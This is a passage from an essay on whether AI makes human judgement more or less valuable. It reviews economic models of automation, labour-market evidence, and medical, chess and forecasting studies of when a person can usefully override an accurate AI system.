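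A small improvement in α is worth pΔ times its size. An AI system therefore makes payoff judgement more valuable only if diagnoses become more accurate. They may not, because a doctor with a good diagnostic system has less reason to put effort into her own diagnosis. Payoff judgement gains value if the system adds more accuracy than her reduced effort takes away.

Suppose a correct treatment is worth £1,000 and the doctor knows what to do 60% of the time.

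| Situation | Correct diagnoses | Cost of effort | Net benefit | Value of raising α from 0.6 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | £200 | £280 | £80 |
| AI, doctor still careful | 90% | £180 | £360 | £90 |
| AI, doctor relaxes | 75% | £50 | £400 | £75 |

A doctor who weighs her time against the patient's benefit in this way will relax, because £400 is more than £360. Diagnoses are then less accurate than they were without AI, and knowing how to treat patients becomes slightly less valuable.

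This can't happen in Agrawal and colleagues' medical example, because they add the system's contribution to the doctor's in a way that guarantees better accuracy. The two effects cancel exactly in the formula they use later to study wages. The mathematics allows all three outcomes, so we would have to watch doctors at work to learn which one occurs.

### Whether the machine can supply judgement too

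Agrawal and colleagues also consider machines that work without a person. They assume that someone must specify such a machine's judgement in advance, and they represent this by multiplying a person's values of γ and α by factors below one. The model therefore assumes that the machine's judgement is always worse than the person's.

A small shortfall in γ causes a proportionally larger shortfall in the number of improvements. If the designer's γ is 0.8 and the machine's is 0.72, the machine will make 2.6 improvements on average, while the designer will make four. To match the designer and her tool, the machine needs a net benefit of 9.3 per improvement, compared with her 6. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive by raising the value of what people do with them.

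That conclusion is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the person's tool improves while the automated system stays the same, and a firm can now use the same AI model for both. The result also reverses if the machine has better judgement than the person. A machine with γ = 0.9 would make nine improvements on average, and would match the designer if each had a net benefit of only 2.7.

Whether the machine's judgement is worse depends on the system and the kind of judgement. Agrawal and colleagues had in mind design systems that follow pre-programmed rules and diagnostic systems that can't adjust to a novel case. That description fits GPT-6 Astra poorly, given how it handled Yang and Wang's impossible problems. Opportunity judgement seems further behind, based on METR's borderline ratings for designing evaluations. A factor below one fairly describes open-ended work today, but there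 is no good reason to treat it as permanent.

Broader studies mostly measure how well models carry out tasks that somebody has already chosen. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations, found that language models matched the quality of an average worker, without editing, on 49.7% of the tasks tested, and did better than an average worker on 27%. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. By the study's estimates, making a task ten times longer would lower a 50% success rate to about 44%.

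### When one weak task spoils the whole

A second argument for the value of human work builds on a model of production that the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, in which a single bad step can ruin the product. This argument doesn't depend on separating prediction from judgement. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to jobs in which machines take over some of the tasks.

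*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the newsletter aleximas, describes a model in which a worker divides h hours among n tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it. The value of the job is the product of these qualities, so the whole job is worthless if the quality of any task is zero. If a machine takes over k of the tasks, she can spend h/(n − k) hours on each of the others instead of h/n. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

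Suppose designing a wall consists of two tasks, analysing the structure and assessing the ground. An engineer has 10 hours, and each hour she spends on a task adds 0.08 to its quality. The design is worth £10,000 times the product of the two qualities. Working alone, she spends 5 hours on each task, reaches a quality of 0.4 on both, and produces a design worth 0.4 × 0.4 × £10,000, or £1,600.

Now a machine does the analysis, and she gives all 10 hours to the ground, which raises the quality of that task to 0.8. The firm gains as long as the quality of the machine's analysis is above 0.2, half that of her own. The next table shows what she adds compared with letting the machine do both tasks.

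| Machine's quality at analysis | Machine's quality at assessing the ground | Value with the engineer | Value without her | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | £4,000 | £500 | £3,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | £7,200 | £900 | £6,300 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | £7,200 | £6,300 | £900 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | £7,200 | £8,100 | −£900 |

Between the first two rows, her assessment of the ground becomes much more valuable, although she does nothing differently, because a better analysis means there is more to lose from misjudging the ground. Then the machine gets better at assessing the ground too, and her contribution falls to £900 while the machine is still worse at it than she is. In the last row, she makes the design worse. Whether her judgement is becoming more valuable depends on whether the machine is improving faster at analysis or at assessing the ground.

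The change may also be sudden. aleximas points out that a firm that automates one task out of twenty still has to employ someone for the other nineteen, but a firm that automates the last task saves a whole salary. The incentive to automate is therefore strongest when little human work is left. A reader commenting on that article expects office workers to become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

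Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give another reason why being better than the machine at a step may not be enough for a person to keep it. They study work in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain, and show that a firm may do best to give AI a step at which people are better. For example, suppose an engineer's choice of foundation is worth £50 more than the machine's, but the machine does the steps on either side. If stopping the work, explaining it to her and restarting it costs £80, the firm will let the machine choose. Demirer and colleagues also found that, in practice, a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do.

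Even when the remaining human task becomes more valuable, fewer people may do it. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that lawyers in this position might instead have less legal work to do, and firms might need fewer of them. The outcome depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

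Demand for structural design may not grow much as design gets cheaper. If design makes up a tenth of the cost of a finished wall, free design can cut the price by a tenth at most, and few people will build a wall just because it costs 10% less. The firm in the earlier example that went from 100 walls a year to 2,000 probably took most of the additional walls from its competitors. Design work might grow more where people now do without an engineer because the fee is too high, as on small building projects.

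### Which tasks the machine takes

Inventory clerks and accounting clerks both lost a lot of routine work to computers after 1980. Employers hired fewer accounting clerks and paid them more, but they hired more inventory clerks and paid them less.

| Occupation (US) | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
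| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. For accounting clerks, computers took over basic bookkeeping and left problems that needed training to solve. Fewer people were qualified to do the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert tasks, such as calculating prices, and left counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could do this work, so employment rose and pay fell.

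Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by counting uncommon, field-specific words in job descriptions, which avoided relying on anyone's opinion of a task. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer.

If AI took over drafting and left the hard technical decisions, their condition implies that engineering would follow the path of the accounting clerks, with fewer engineers on higher pay. But in the tests described earlier, the best models did much better on difficult mechanics problems than on routine changes to drawings. If firms automate in that order, they will remove some of the most expert work first and leave people keeping drawings consistent, which is a less favourable prospect for engineers. Judgement about ground conditions or the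 client would still require expertise, so the outcome depends on whether that work stays in the same job as the drawings.

Cheaper prediction may not make judgement more valuable, because employers can rearrange jobs. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read images. The hospital could combine consulting other doctors and supervising the AI system in one broad job, or split them between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. Autor and Thompson, by contrast, assume that the tasks people still do stay together in the original occupation.

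### Machines that imitate people

Developers choose what AI systems to build, although the argument so far has treated the systems' abilities as given. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that developers have put too much effort into machines that imitate people. His title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Machines tend to substitute for workers when they reproduce what the workers already do, and to complement them when they make new things possible.

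Brynjolfsson is concerned about workers' power as well as their pay. Workers whom an employer can't replace can insist on a share of what they help to produce. The trap he describes is that workers replaced by machines depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines and have no leverage to change the arrangement.

He also thinks imitation creates less wealth. He imagines engineers in ancient Greece who automate every job of their day, including herding sheep, making pots and repairing carts. The Greeks would have a great deal of leisure but no modern medicine, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Managers nevertheless like to replace one worker at a time because they don't have to redesign the business, and researchers like to imitate human abilities because they know the task is possible. CivilCADBench, for example, scores models on how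 closely they reproduce the sheets that human designers drew.

An engineer who leaves a firm takes her knowledge of London Clay with her, which gives her some bargaining power. Once the firm has recorded that knowledge and trained a system on it, the firm owns a copy. Her judgement may then be as important as ever to the design of walls, even though she has become less important to the firm.

The distinction between imitation and augmentation is hard to apply to a particular system, however, because the same model can serve as a tool or an agent. A machine can also replace people at one task and complement them at another. In the O-ring example, the machine imitated only the engineer's analysis, which made her assessment of the ground more valuable. Brynjolfsson's warning therefore applies most clearly to machines that imitate the whole job.

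### If machines can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, starts from the opposite premise, that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power will keep growing without limit. He makes no exception for judgement, and lists decision-making among the kinds of work that an economy can't grow without.

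*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lecture by Autor, expresses the argument in two formulas. The first, for the period before the change, multiplies computing power by labour, so growth in one makes the other more productive. The second adds them, and a worker's contribution then equals the computing power she saves.

Suppose there are 100 workers. At first, output is the square root of computing power times labour. Later, machines can do everything, and output is computing power plus two units for each worker.

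| Stage | Computing power | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are essential | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| People are essential | 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| Machines can do everything | 400 | 600 | 2 | 33% |
| Machines can do everything | 4,000 | 4,200 | 2 | 5% |

While people are essential, better machines raise their wages, as Agrawal and colleagues would predict. Once people are no longer essential, computing power can grow tenfold without raising wages. People may still have jobs, and Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. But no worker can earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing power, and output would hardly fall if half the workforce stopped working.

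Some professions could still suffer large losses during the transition. Restrepo finds that when a software breakthrough lets machines do the last task that belongs to a skill, the wage for that skill drops at once, because it had been high only while nobody could automate that task. If computing power is the scarce resource instead, the wage adjusts gradually. The sudden drop resembles the last rows of the O-ring table.

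Restrepo's premise is as strong as that of Agrawal and colleagues, but it leads to the opposite conclusion. He argues that even a therapist's human touch is replaceable, because a patient would accept a machine with enough ability and unlimited time. That may be true of many patients, but a machine can't satisfy a law that requires a human being, however much computing power it has. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income eventually approaches zero, but a result from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, included in Autor's lecture, shows how much such exceptions matter. In their model, if some tasks permanently require people, labour's share eventually approaches 100%, because the tasks that machines can do become so cheap.

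Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, ask the narrower question of when a single organisation should replace an employee with AI. They conclude that it should do so when AI costs less, after adding the expected cost of mistakes. They assume that the cost of AI rises no faster than the cost of people as work demands more skill.

Suppose a technician costs £40 an hour and a senior engineer £150, and AI can do an hour of the technician's work for £5 and an hour of the engineer's for £10. Each person's mistakes cost an average of £20 an hour. AI's mistakes cost £30 an hour on the technician's work, so the firm saves £25 an hour by replacing the technician. On the engineer's work they cost £200, so replacing her would cost the firm an extra £40 an hour. If better models cut that £200 to £100, the firm saves £60 an hour by replacing her, more than it saves on the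 technician. Judgement therefore protects a highly paid job only while the extra cost of AI's mistakes exceeds the difference in hourly price. Banerjee and Singh present their results as conditional on the assumption about costs, not as a forecast.

### Wages and jobs so far

Economists have hardly tested whether AI raises the value of judgement specifically, because few studies separate judgement from other skills. Agrawal and colleagues point to one exception. Roldán-Monés (2024) gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters made clearer arguments with it, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues treat clarity as part of implementation and the other qualities as closer to judgement. On that reading, AI substituted for skill in implementation and complemented judgement, but Roldán-Monés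 did not set out to measure either.

Most early workplace studies found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between workers. Less productive call-centre staff and less experienced programmers gained the most. Agrawal and colleagues expect this to reverse. A tool that saves a skilled worker one hour may save a worker half as skilled two hours, so the first tools narrow the gap. As implementation becomes easy for everyone, differences in opportunity judgement account for more of the gap that remains. A study of small businesses in Kenya may be an early sign of this reversal, since AI advice did not help the weakest businesses.

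The reversal may depend as much on how firms use AI as on how capable it is. In his lecture, Autor describes a model by Ide and Talamàs (2025) in which AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it gives them cheap expertise. AI that can work alone helps the most knowledgeable, who can direct many agents at once, and harms the least knowledgeable, who have to compete with it. Autor calls the model elegant but doubts its relevance. If the model is right, we can learn little about AI agents from the early studies of AI advisers.

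The best-known study of how chatbots affect pay and hours is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and legal professionals, at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official employment records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Users saved roughly 3% of their working time.

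These results count against both sides' more dramatic claims, but only for the chatbots of that period. Results from a tool that saves 3% of the working week are weak evidence of what happens when agents complete whole tasks. Payroll records can also miss real changes. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and routine debugging and spends the saved time refining a tool. Her salary and hours stay the same, although she may now spend much more of her day exercising judgement.

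Evidence from the United States is more recent and harder to interpret. In a March 2026 lecture, Autor called current conclusions about AI and job losses controversial. The lecture includes payroll data on young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, and charts comparing job advertisements in exposed occupations with interest rates. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, as chatbots were spreading, so either could have caused a fall in hiring over those years.

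Some employers say AI is the reason for their job cuts. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey's company Block announced in February that it would cut its workforce from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. A company that had hired too many people would also have good reason to give this explanation.

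## When a person improves on a machine that is usually right

An employer who keeps a person working beside an accurate machine pays her for the cases where she is right and the machine is wrong. Psychologists studied such cases long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a psychiatric patient would recover. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, who often had more information. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared experts with formulas across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

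Meehl also described a case where a person should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should expect him to stay at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data behind it. Rustell's engineer was in a similar position when she remembered the service trench, because the AI system that designed the wall had no information about it.

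A broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula, because it almost settles the question and anybody can check it. Engineers' reasons are usually weaker, such as a contractor who seems careless or ground that looks wrong. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so overrule it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

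### How good a reason has to be

Suppose an engineer and a machine each judge whether there is hidden water at 1,000 sites. The machine is right 95% of the time and the engineer 80%, and their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong where the machine is wrong than elsewhere. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the machine is right at 0.95 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 190 sites, and only the engineer is right at 0.80 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 40. She is therefore right in 40 of 230 disagreements, or 17%.

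If she could identify those 40 sites and override the machine only there, accuracy would rise from 95% to 99%. If the machine were instead right 99% of the time, the engineer alone would be right at 8 sites and the machine alone at 198. She would then be right in 4% of disagreements, and overriding the machine at only those 8 sites would raise accuracy by just 0.8 percentage points.

In practice, she has to go by the strength of her reasons. Against the first machine, the odds in a disagreement start at 190 to 40 against her, or 4.75 to 1. To justify an override, she needs some further evidence that is more than 4.75 times as likely to turn up when she is right as when the machine is. Against the second machine the odds are 198 to 8, so the evidence has to be about 25 to 1. In general, if the machine is right with probability m and the person with probability h, the evidence has to exceed:

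[m / (1 − m)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

At 99.9%, the figure is about 250 to 1.

Suppose the engineer overrides the machine only when she has a specific reason, such as remembering a trench. If she has such a reason in 75% of the disagreements where she is right and 10% of those where she is wrong, having one multiplies the odds that she is right by 7.5.

| Per 1,000 sites | Machine right 95% of the time | Machine right 99% of the time |
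|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 230 | 206 |
| Disagreements in which the engineer is right | 40 (17%) | 8 (4%) |
| Evidence needed to override | 4.75 to 1 | About 25 to 1 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Right answers she spoils | 19 | 20 |
| Final accuracy | 96.1% | 97.6% |

Her reasons for overruling the machine are equally good in both columns. Acting on them improves the weaker machine's results but worsens the stronger machine's, because the stronger machine makes far fewer errors for her to correct and gives slightly more right answers that she could change to wrong ones.

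The engineer can improve less on the machine when they make the same errors. Suppose she is still right 80% of the time, but she and the 95% machine rely on the same misleading borehole records, so she is right at only 10 of the 50 sites where it is wrong, instead of 40. She is now right in 10 of 170 disagreements, or 6%. Even if she overrode the machine only when she was right, accuracy would rise by just one percentage point. She now needs evidence of 16 to 1 in her favour to break even, so overriding the machine on her 7.5-to-1 evidence would do more harm than good. Agreement between them is also less reassuring, because both are wrong at nearly 5% of the sites where they agree, compared with 1.3% if their errors were independent.

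So far, the calculation has treated every mistake as equally costly. In the earlier example, a failed wall cost £2 million and the drainage that would have saved it cost £30,000, so drainage is worth installing wherever the chance of water exceeds 1.5%. A 4% chance that the engineer is right would easily be enough. But the 4% figure assumes that wet and dry sites are equally common, and in the example only one site in fifty is wet.

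Suppose there are 100,000 such sites, 2,000 of them wet, and that the engineer and the 99% machine are each as accurate on wet sites as on dry ones. The machine misses 20 of the wet sites, and the engineer recognises 16 of those. She also wrongly predicts water at about 19,400 dry sites where the machine is right. When she predicts water and the machine does not, she therefore has about a 0.08% chance of being right. Her opinion alone would justify spending about £1,600 on a further check, but not £30,000 on drainage. To justify the drainage, she would need a specific reason that was about 19 times as likely to occur to her at a wet site as at a dry one.

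### Experiments on people working with AI

The threshold for a useful override depends on whether the person or the AI system is better at the task, and so did the results of combining them in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could combine experiments with different scoring systems. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI system was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI system alone. Across all the experiments, the combination did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better.

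Two of the experiments are closely comparable because the researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems of equal accuracy. The last column of the table gives the calculated share of cases in which at least one partner would be right if their errors were independent. That share is the best result they could reach by always choosing the right partner.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible |
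|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People using the AI system gained 9 of a possible 14 points on the birds but lost 4 on the hotel reviews, where they could have gained 15. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The hotel reviews support this. Evidence slightly better than 2-to-1 was enough to justify overriding the AI system, but participants, who did barely better than chance on their own, apparently didn't have it.

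In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Results were worse when people chose among fixed options than when they created something, such as a text or an image. Creative work showed a small average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone, but there were few experiments and the true gain could be zero. Much of an engineer's work is closer to creating something than to choosing among fixed options, so the losses may be smaller than these results suggest when she develops a design with AI.

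Most of those experiments used AI systems that predate chatbots. Two years later, the same researchers returned to the question with a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) considered only generative AI, and their October results cover 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Removing eight experiments with unusual results reduced that loss to 0.20.

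The pattern survived a large change in technology, which is perhaps surprising. The agents may have misread some papers, though a second agent, built on a different company's model, checked figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. A more serious limitation is that Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so few of the experiments can have used the models of late 2026. Combinations did better where the person and the AI system handled different parts of a task. That fits the calculation, since a person doing her own part can't replace the machine's right answers with wrong ones, but the experiments differed in many other ways that could also explain the result.

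### Doctors and diagnosis

Medicine has the most detailed trials. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

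This result became a standard example of people failing to benefit from a better machine, but part of the gap may have come from the doctors' inexperience with language models. More than half of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 had rarely or never used one, while the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. Later trials changed how doctors worked with the model.

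In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues trained doctors in Pakistan to use language models before testing them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring with a customised version of GPT-4. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, then the system listed their points of agreement and disagreement and critiqued each diagnosis. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) showed doctors a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases.

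| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the doctor did | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first three rows give scores for the quality of reasoning, and the last gives the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, so the rows are not comparable. In all three later trials, doctors did much better with the model's help but did not beat the model alone. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues came closest. With 70 doctors, the researchers could not distinguish the scores of doctors using the model from the model's own.

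Other studies found similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care, which often have no single right answer. The doctors scored higher with GPT-4, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that they took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. In *RareLens* (2026), doctors improved substantially with help from a model built for rare diseases, but still scored lower than the model alone.

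Bentegeac and colleagues recorded the doctors' answers before and after they saw GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and stayed wrong on the other 93. Only one of their 69 initially correct answers became wrong after they saw a mistaken suggestion. In these cases, doctors ended up with many more wrong answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, can produce the opposite result.

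Doctors who expected AI suggestions were right in 25% of cases before they saw any, compared with 37% for the group without AI. They may have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise, like the doctor in the economists' model who relaxes when she has a good diagnostic system. The two groups may also have differed by chance.

Everett and colleagues found a way that a doctor and a model can come to share errors while working on a case. When the doctor went first, the model received her answers before producing an analysis that was meant to be independent. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor who takes the model's agreement as confirmation may therefore be relying on a repetition of her own opinion. An engineer could run into the same problem if she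 explains why she thinks her design is safe before asking an AI system to check it.

In a written case, a clinician has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and put them in the text, so the doctor in the trial knows nothing about the patient that the model lacks. This is one reason Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor. The trials are good evidence about how well people override a model when both have the same information, but poor evidence about cases like the retaining wall, where the engineer had seen and remembered things that were not in the file.

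Trials with real patients restore that advantage, at least in principle. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Nigeria who drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinics then saw the same patients and made their own decisions. The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But they were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation when it matched the doctor's decision, and on average their diagnoses came no closer to the doctors'. In the earlier calculation, their reasons for accepting or rejecting advice would count as barely better than 1-to-1 evidence. Health workers with less training than doctors may find it hardest to judge such advice.

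The best results come from breast screening, where the Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and their reading workload was 44% lower (Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists working with AI do better than AI alone.

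### Chess and forecasting

Chess players used to beat computers, then could improve on the computers' play, and now have almost nothing to add to it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers against opponents who included grandmasters with computers of their own. They were better at choosing which positions to have the programs examine deeply, and at comparing the answers.

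Schneier (2025), a security technologist, writes in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* that a good chess player with a good computer could for a time beat either alone, but that the best computer now simply wins. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game at the highest level ends in a draw. Schneier expects that in many other tasks with a factual answer, people and AI will also do best together for a period, and then AI will do best alone.

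The calculation shows how this could happen without players getting worse. As the programs made fewer mistakes, a player needed stronger evidence to justify overriding a move, and eventually human understanding of chess could no longer provide it. The amateurs' skill at directing several programs also lost its value once a single program could search well enough by itself.

Chess, however, is an especially favourable case for machines. The position and the rules contain everything that bears on the best move, and a program can practise against itself millions of times, with a clear result at the end of each game. In engineering, a building site can have undocumented trenches, and a mistake in a structure may take decades to show. The period in which a person can still improve on the machine could therefore last much longer in engineering than it did in chess, but only where people keep getting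 information that the machine does not have.

Forecasting lies between the two. A forecaster who estimates the chance that a government will fall by August has to deal with surprises, but many of them appear in the news, where a machine can also read about them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been 20 points.

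The two teams can have tied scores and still misjudge different questions. If they do, combining their forecasts should help most at this stage, because neither has a large advantage for the other to dilute. Combining them will add little if both teams read the same news and reason about it in the same way. The change has been fast enough that a firm designing its work around a tie may find that the tie has ended before the new arrangement is in place.

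### Adopting the machine's answer or weighing it

Someone who combines forecasts treats each one as evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether we should treat a more reliable authority this way. Linda Zagzebski has argued that when an authority is more likely than you to be right, its judgement should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the same view about machines "AI preemptionism". He defends the rival "total evidence" view, that the machine's answer is one reason among others, though often a strong one.

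The main argument for replacing human judgement comes from track records. If a machine is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answer every time, because mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate. The physicians who rejected 93 correct suggestions from GPT-5 would have done better by accepting all of its suggestions.

The claim about mixing is mathematically false, though. Suppose an engineer and a machine each estimate how far a foundation will settle, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Statisticians can calculate how much weight to give the engineer's estimate to minimize the combined error.

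| Engineer's typical error | Machine's typical error | Correlation of their errors | Best weight on the engineer | Combined typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 5 mm | 0 | 50% | 3.5 mm |
| 10 mm | 5 mm | 0 | 20% | 4.5 mm |
| 20 mm | 5 mm | 0 | 6% | 4.9 mm |
| 10 mm | 5 mm | 0.5 | 0% | 5 mm |

In the second row, the engineer is only half as accurate as the machine, and including her estimate still reduces the error by a tenth. So the total evidence view is right about someone who knows the correct weights. But as the machine improves, or as its errors overlap more with hers, the best weight for her estimate approaches zero and the two views lead to nearly the same answer, or exactly the same answer in the last row.

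A person who doesn't know the weights can easily do worse than one who adopts the machine's answer. If the engineer in the third row gives the two estimates equal weight, the combined error is more than 10 mm, twice the machine's own. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan. The second mistake is easy to make because a doctor's opinion feels like separate evidence even when both it and the prediction come from the same image.

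Lange has three objections to replacement, and thinks each applies more strongly to machines than to human experts. An authority's judgement may not reflect everything you know, and a machine's excellent record may lead you to assume that its judgement does. A machine may also give no sign that it is failing, whereas a human expert hesitates or contradicts herself. And a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasons without getting new ones.

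The last two objections are stronger against a system that only outputs a label than against a language model, which can explain its answer and express doubt. But its explanation can be persuasive and still be wrong. The first objection, Meehl's broken leg, applies to any system that lacks a decisive fact, however accurate the system is.

Lange's own rule allows for this. A user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she should defer. He thinks few current systems have earned deference even on these terms, because that requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice exceptions.

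The word "otherwise" makes Lange's view closer to the preemptionists' than his description of their dispute suggests. Under both views, an engineer who merely disagrees with a much more reliable machine must defer. They differ over exceptions, and here the rule is too permissive because it sets no minimum strength for the user's reasons. An engineer can nearly always think of something that the machine plausibly did not take into account. If she overrides the machine whenever she does, she will repeat the mistake that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described. The calculation suggests also requiring stronger evidence as the machine's accuracy rises, from about 5 to 1 at 95% to 25 to 1 at 99%. Few people could estimate the strength of their own evidence that precisely, but an organisation could record its staff's overrides and count how many turned out to be right.

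Lange also mentions that a user can give the system the missing fact and ask again, which Meehl's clinicians could not do. A formula that predicts cinema visits can't account for a broken leg unless somebody rebuilds the formula, but a language model can do so as soon as a user mentions the injury. If Rustell's engineer had told the AI system about the old trench, it might well have recommended more boreholes, and she would have had nothing to override. If it had still assessed the ground as safe, and explained why the trench did not matter, she would have had less reason to insist. In either case, the system could have taken the trench into account only because she had remembered it and thought it worth mentioning.

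## Whether people can still check the work

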